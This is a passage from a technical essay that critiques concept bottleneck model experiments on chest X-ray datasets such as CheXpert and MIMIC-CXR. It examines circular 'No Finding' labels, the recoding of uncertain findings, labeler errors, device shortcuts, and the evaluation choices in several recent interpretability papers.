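This head assigns a "No Finding" probability of 0.993 to an X-ray with no pathology and 0.007 to an X-ray with any pathology, whether an old rib fracture or a pneumothorax.

Correcting every concept therefore gives the head all the information it needs to repeat the labeler's calculation. If accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, this would show that the head had learned to check whether any of 12 concepts was marked present. It would provide little evidence about diagnostic reasoning, in which a radiologist decides what a combination of findings means.

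The rule also affects the middle of the intervention curve. One finding is enough to make an X-ray abnormal, but all 12 must be absent for it to be normal. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* includes an ideal ordering that uses the correct answer to choose each concept, and performance quickly approached 100% with it. For an abnormal chest X-ray, this ordering only has to pick one pathology that is present.

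Laguna and colleagues dropped every X-ray with an uncertain label, which keeps the rule intact but also removes difficult cases. They kept 49,408 of CheXpert's 65,240 patients, with one image each. Their post-hoc concept model responded poorly to interventions on X-rays, which they compared to its behavior on synthetic data with missing concepts. But if the labeler followed its rule, no concepts were missing from the X-ray data, because the pathology labels determine the target. A likelier reason is that they trained the model's head on the encoder's scores, so it may not suit the true labels.

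### When an uncertain finding becomes an absent one

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the X-rays with uncertain labels and recodes those labels as 0. This breaks the rule, because the labeler had already counted the uncertain findings as reasons against "No Finding". Two short reports show the problem:

| Report | Labeler's output | Concepts after recoding | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
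| "No acute disease" | No pathology positive or uncertain | All 0 | No Finding |
| "Possible pneumonia" | Pneumonia uncertain | All 0 | Not "No Finding" |

The head receives the same 13 zeros for a normal X-ray and for one with only an uncertain finding, but the correct "No Finding" answers are opposite. Suppose that of every 100 training X-rays with only zeros, 80 are normal and 20 have an uncertain finding (invented figures). The head must give all 100 the same "No Finding" probability, and the best choice is 0.80. At a cutoff of 0.5, this misclassifies the 20 with an uncertain finding.

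A correction can then make the prediction worse. For example, a "No Finding" head trained on such data might have a logit of $1.39 - 6\sum c_i$. For the patient with possible pneumonia, the encoder gives pneumonia a score of 0.6 and every other finding 0. The "No Finding" probability is 0.10, so the model correctly predicts that there is a finding. If the experimenter "corrects" pneumonia to 0, which is further from what the radiologist wrote than 0.6 was, the probability rises to 0.80 and the prediction becomes wrong.

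Such cases may be common. In CheXpert's training data, 15,658 examinations have an uncertain label for pneumonia and only 4,576 have a positive one. Recoding uncertain labels as absent therefore marks pneumonia as absent in 77% of the examinations whose reports described it as present or possible. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that some corrections made predictions worse, and attributes this to rare concepts and an approximate search for the best order of corrections. On the X-rays, recoding could be another cause.

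Researchers can avoid the contradiction by recoding the findings before computing the target. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026), a paper on language models for hospital notes, defines an "any disease" label in two ways, one that counts only positive findings and one that also counts uncertain ones. Drawing an intervention curve under each definition would show how much a result depends on the uncertain labels. Both definitions include support devices, though, so a patient with a pacemaker and clear lungs would count as having a disease.

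### How often the labeler is wrong

Two teams checked the labeler against radiologists who read the same reports. Irvin and colleagues used 1,000 reports from Stanford, and Johnson and colleagues used 687 from Boston. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for recognizing that a report denies a finding or is uncertain about it:

| Finding | Denial, Stanford | Denial, Boston | Uncertainty, Stanford | Uncertainty, Boston |
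|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.727 | found none of 14 |
| Edema | 0.962 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.207 |
| Pneumonia | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.817 | 0.473 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.167 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.511 |

The labeler was much worse at recognizing uncertainty in Boston than at the hospital where its developers wrote the rules. Some of the Boston figures rest on few uncertain reports, such as eight for pneumothorax and ten for edema, but there were 62 for pneumonia. The labeler marked 86 Boston reports as uncertain about pneumonia, and the radiologist agreed with only 35 of them (both counts are calculated from the published precision and recall). Researchers who drop or recode uncertain X-rays therefore often drop or recode the wrong ones.

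The labeler also missed 24 of the 83 statements ruling out pneumonia in the Boston sample. If it marks one of these cases as positive, the "correction" inserts a disease the radiologist had ruled out.

"No Finding" was one of the least reliable labels in the Boston sample, where the radiologist agreed with 26 of the roughly 68 reports the labeler marked that way. Johnson and colleagues had chosen the sample to include many pathologies, so it contained few normal X-rays. If the labeler made errors at the same rates across MIMIC-CXR, where it marks 33% of examinations as "No Finding", about 87% of those labels would be right.

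Because the target depends on the concepts, one labeling mistake can make both labels wrong. *CheXbert* (2020), which presents a newer labeler based on a language model, gives the example "Heart is mildly enlarged". The older labeler leaves cardiomegaly blank because its rules look for "the heart" or "heart size". If a report said nothing else, the labeler would also mark the X-ray as "No Finding". Suppose the encoder detects the enlarged heart and gives it 0.9, so the model reports an abnormal X-ray. Replacing 0.9 with 0 changes the answer to "No Finding", which matches the label, so the intervention curve goes up even though the edit made both the concept and the diagnosis wrong.

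*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* is vulnerable to this problem because it took its test X-rays from CheXpert's training set, where the labeler produced the labels.

### What the report says and what the image shows

Better software would solve only part of the problem, because a report and an image contain different information, so even an expert's reading of the report is a flawed substitute for looking at the X-ray. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a program that predicts from a report what radiologists would find in the image. Measured against radiologists who had examined the images, the program's average F1 score was 0.14 higher than that of a rule-based labeler and 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of radiologists who had labeled the reports.

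One reason is that radiologists leave findings out of their reports. A report on the position of a new breathing tube may not mention an old fracture that is plainly visible. If the encoder detects the fracture, correcting its prediction to 0 introduces an error.

Reports also contain information from outside the image. An example report from Johnson and colleagues mentions air and fluid around a lung that an earlier X-ray showed but the current one does not show well. The labeler marks pneumothorax as uncertain. If an experimenter enters it as present, the head receives information from the patient's history, while the encoder's low score may have been correct for the current image. "Heart size is stable" is a similar case, since only someone with the earlier X-ray knows whether the heart is enlarged.

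Radiologists at Stanford often write that a finding may be "atelectasis versus consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and the labeler marks both as uncertain. When Irvin and colleagues had radiologists examine the images, many of these cases turned out to be atelectasis without consolidation. In those cases, recoding all uncertain labels to the same value gets atelectasis wrong if the value is 0 and consolidation wrong if it is 1.

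They also compared their classifier and the report labels with the majority vote of five radiologists on 500 examinations. For four of the five findings, all except atelectasis, the report labels were no better than the classifier, even when the researchers resolved every uncertain label in the reports' favor. Changing the classifier's findings to match the report labels could therefore have made them less accurate. A weaker concept encoder might still benefit, since this classifier was a strong one that combined many saved versions of a network.

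The five radiologists' votes are a better source of corrections, but they cover only 500 examinations. If roughly 9% of these are normal, as in the training data, only about 44 would count as "No Finding". Labels from a program such as VisualCheXbert are available in larger numbers, but a program that infers an unmentioned finding from the rest of the report may make the concept labels more strongly correlated than the findings are.

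### Findings that overlap, and devices that give the answer away

Some of the 13 concepts include others. The heart is part of the cardiomediastinal outline, the shadow in the middle of a chest X-ray, so an enlarged heart normally enlarges the outline too. The labeler marked 23,002 CheXpert examinations as positive for cardiomegaly but only 9,020 as positive for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, so at least 13,982 are positive for the first and not the second. Correcting both concepts to their labels in these examinations gives the head a pair of values that makes little anatomical sense. Setting enlarged cardiomediastinum to positive whenever cardiomegaly is positive would make the pair consistent, but the values would then differ from the labels the head was trained on.

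Other findings occur together because one disease causes them. Heart failure can produce edema (fluid in the lung tissue), effusions and an enlarged heart in the same patient. When all three are present, the head that reproduces the labeler's rule gives a "No Finding" logit of −25. Removing the effusion raises the logit to −15, but the probability stays at practically zero. The change in the logit shows that the effusion had an effect, but someone who looked only at the diagnosis would conclude that it didn't matter, even though the effusion alone would have been enough to make the X-ray abnormal.

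Support devices appear in 56% of CheXpert's training examinations and 29% of those in MIMIC-CXR. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest tube, so an encoder could learn to score pneumothorax from the tube, much as the skin encoder scored streaks from a ruler. Testing for this requires X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax but no tube, the patients for whom a new diagnosis matters most. Text on the image can give similar hints. When Johnson and colleagues checked images for private information, their reviewers found location text such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit).

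A head can also use devices as a shortcut, even though the rule for "No Finding" ignores them. Sick patients have more tubes and lines, so if the encoder detects pathologies poorly, a head trained on its scores may learn to treat devices as evidence of disease. Suppose this head's logit is $1 - 3\sum c_i - 1.5\,c_{\text{device}}$. For a patient with a pacemaker and clear lungs, the encoder scores the device at 0.5 and every pathology at 0, so the "No Finding" probability is 0.56. Correcting the device score to 1 lowers the probability to 0.38, which makes a correct prediction wrong.

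A system that accounts for labeling costs could run into this case early. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, the easiest concepts cost 1 unit to label and the hardest cost 10. Devices are easy to recognize, so the system may first request a label for the only concept that the rule does not use.

### When the expert is unsure

Both studies that use "No Finding" as the target used dataset labels in place of a human expert. A radiologist would often be uncertain, but in the X-ray experiments by Laguna and colleagues, every corrected value was a definite yes or no. They do cite *Human uncertainty in concept-based AI systems*, by Collins and colleagues (2023), among earlier work on modeling uncertainty.

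Irvin and colleagues gave their radiologists four options for each finding: present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, and absent. They then merged the first two into "positive" and the last two into "negative". A model that takes probabilities could use the four original answers. The encoder's score for the patient with possible pneumonia was 0.6. Suppose a radiologist thinks pneumonia is possible but unlikely and enters 0.3. The head with a logit of $1.39 - 6\sum c_i$ then gives a "No Finding" probability of 0.40, compared with 0.80 after a correction to 0 and 0.01 after a correction to 1. The output still indicates a possible abnormality, which agrees with the labeler's rule.

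The signed-change test also works with such answers. Lowering pneumonia from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the logit by 1.8, as the weight of −6 implies. An experimenter can therefore check the head's response without knowing whether the patient had pneumonia.

Experts differ in how readily they express doubt. The radiologists consulted for *CLEAR* noted that cautious colleagues may choose "uncertain" where the evidence suggests a finding is likely. Two radiologists who see the same thing could therefore enter 0.6 and 1. Entering the share of a panel that sees the finding, such as three out of five, would reduce the influence of one person's habits. A head trained only on zeros and ones may still respond badly to values in between.

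### Concepts chosen by a radiologist

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) used terms that a radiologist chose in about 20 minutes instead of the standard concept list. They grouped the terms into 17 concepts, such as "mass", "nodule" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where vessels and airways enter the lung). A program then searched MIMIC-CXR reports for matching phrases. They trained their model, XpertXAI, on data from 35,893 pairs of X-rays and reports, with five diseases and "healthy" as the possible diagnoses. Their "lung cancer" label was the dataset's "Lung Lesion" label renamed, so it came from reports rather than biopsies.

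XpertXAI explains a diagnosis by listing the two concepts with the highest encoder scores. However, its head is a decision tree, which may have used other concepts to reach the diagnosis. If the tree predicted cancer based only on an irregular hilum, which scored 0.6, while "opacities" scored 0.9 and "infection" 0.7, the explanation would list opacities and infection and omit the irregular hilum.

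A radiologist rated the explanations for 60 X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). All the explanations for the 20 healthy patients and most of those for the 40 with cancer received a 3. Heatmaps scored far lower. This is good evidence of plausibility, but from a single rater. The study does not test faithfulness, because the researchers did not change concept scores and rerun the head. An easy improvement would be to read the explanation from the path each X-ray takes through the tree.

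The same team's next model, described in Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reverses the direction of the head. XpertCausal first models how diseases produce findings. If $y_j = 1$ means that disease $j$ is present, the probability of finding $k$ is

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j = 1}(1 - \eta_{jk})$$

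Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to finding $k$, and $\lambda_k$ allows for findings with no modeled cause. A radiologist marked each link as strong, weak or absent, and training could adjust only the links the radiologist had allowed. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

Suppose heart failure has a prior probability of 0.1, its link to an enlarged heart is 0.73, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The heart is then enlarged in 74% of patients with heart failure and 5% of the others. An enlarged heart raises the probability of heart failure to 0.62, and a normal-sized heart lowers it to 0.03. The diagnosis depends on the concept score even though the links run from disease to finding, so the usual intervention would work.

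Rafferty and colleagues didn't run an intervention test on XpertCausal. On 40,083 pairs of X-rays and radiology reports with 11 concepts, the model had an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned all its links from data and 0.736 for XpertXAI. XpertCausal ranks concepts by their contribution to the diagnosis, which is a better basis for a faithful explanation than the encoder scores alone. But the researchers evaluated these rankings by how many of the findings in the radiology reports they contained, which mostly measures whether the concepts are correct.

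In the XpertCausal paper, "graph faithfulness" means agreement between the model's links and the radiologist's, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. The average strength of the links that the radiologist had ruled out was 0 in XpertCausal, because training could not create those links, and 0.092 in the version that learned its links. The learned version had a link of 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", which makes no medical sense, but an explanation that reported the link would describe that model faithfully. The link may come from reports that describe a pneumothorax and also call the heart unremarkable.

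The new labels are circular in the same way as "No Finding". Both the concepts and the diagnoses come from phrases in the same report, and "No Relevant Finding" means that none of the other five diagnoses is present. Correcting the concepts would again give the head some of the text from which the program derived the diagnosis.

### Changing concepts until the answer is right

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, do change concept scores. They connect an existing image network to a vision-language model, score clinical concepts and fit a linear head. For each wrong prediction, they then search for an edit that corrects it:

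1. Rank the concepts by how strongly the correct diagnosis responds to a small change in each score.
2. Set the first concept to 0 and then to 1, and check whether either value produces the correct diagnosis.
3. If neither does, try all four combinations for the first two concepts, then all eight for the first three, up to a fixed limit.
4. Save the edited scores with the correct diagnosis, and retrain the head on these examples.

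The search uses the true diagnosis but not the patient's true findings. In the earlier melanoma example, the encoder gave 0.8 to the veil, 0.2 to the streaks and 0.7 to the pigment network, and the melanoma probability was 0.574. If the lesion is harmless, the search starts with the streaks, which have the largest weight, and sets them to 0. The probability falls to 0.475, so the search stops and saves the edit. But the dermatologist had seen streaks in this lesion, so the encoder's score for them was already too low. The false alarm came partly from its high score for a normal pigment network. Retraining on this edit would teach the head that a lesion with a veil and no streaks is harmless, even though this lesion had streaks.

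Thapa and colleagues say that their edits separate causal concepts from spurious ones. A successful edit shows that the head responds to the concept, which is a limited test of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the concept is medically relevant.

The edits mainly serve to improve predictions, and the gains were small:

| Data | Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
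| CheXpert 5x200, 1,000 X-rays with five findings | Accuracy | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| CheXpert 5x200 | Average F1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Ovarian ultrasound, 164 test samples | Accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ovarian ultrasound, 644 samples unlike the training data | Accuracy | 74.0% | 75.3% |

The gain on the larger ultrasound set amounts to about eight samples. On the smaller set, the concept model stayed four points below the original network's 89.0%. The paper reports no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many of the 1,000 X-rays were used for testing. A two-point difference would be 20 X-rays if the researchers tested on all 1,000, and four X-rays if they tested on 200. The paper describes the X-ray gains as "across-the-board", but the AUC for edema fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

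The concept labels for the X-rays were extracted from the reports, and those for the ultrasound images were derived from clinical records. These labels are enough for a better test. Setting the concept scores to the labels, and then to the opposite values, would show how the original head responds to each finding before any retraining changes it.
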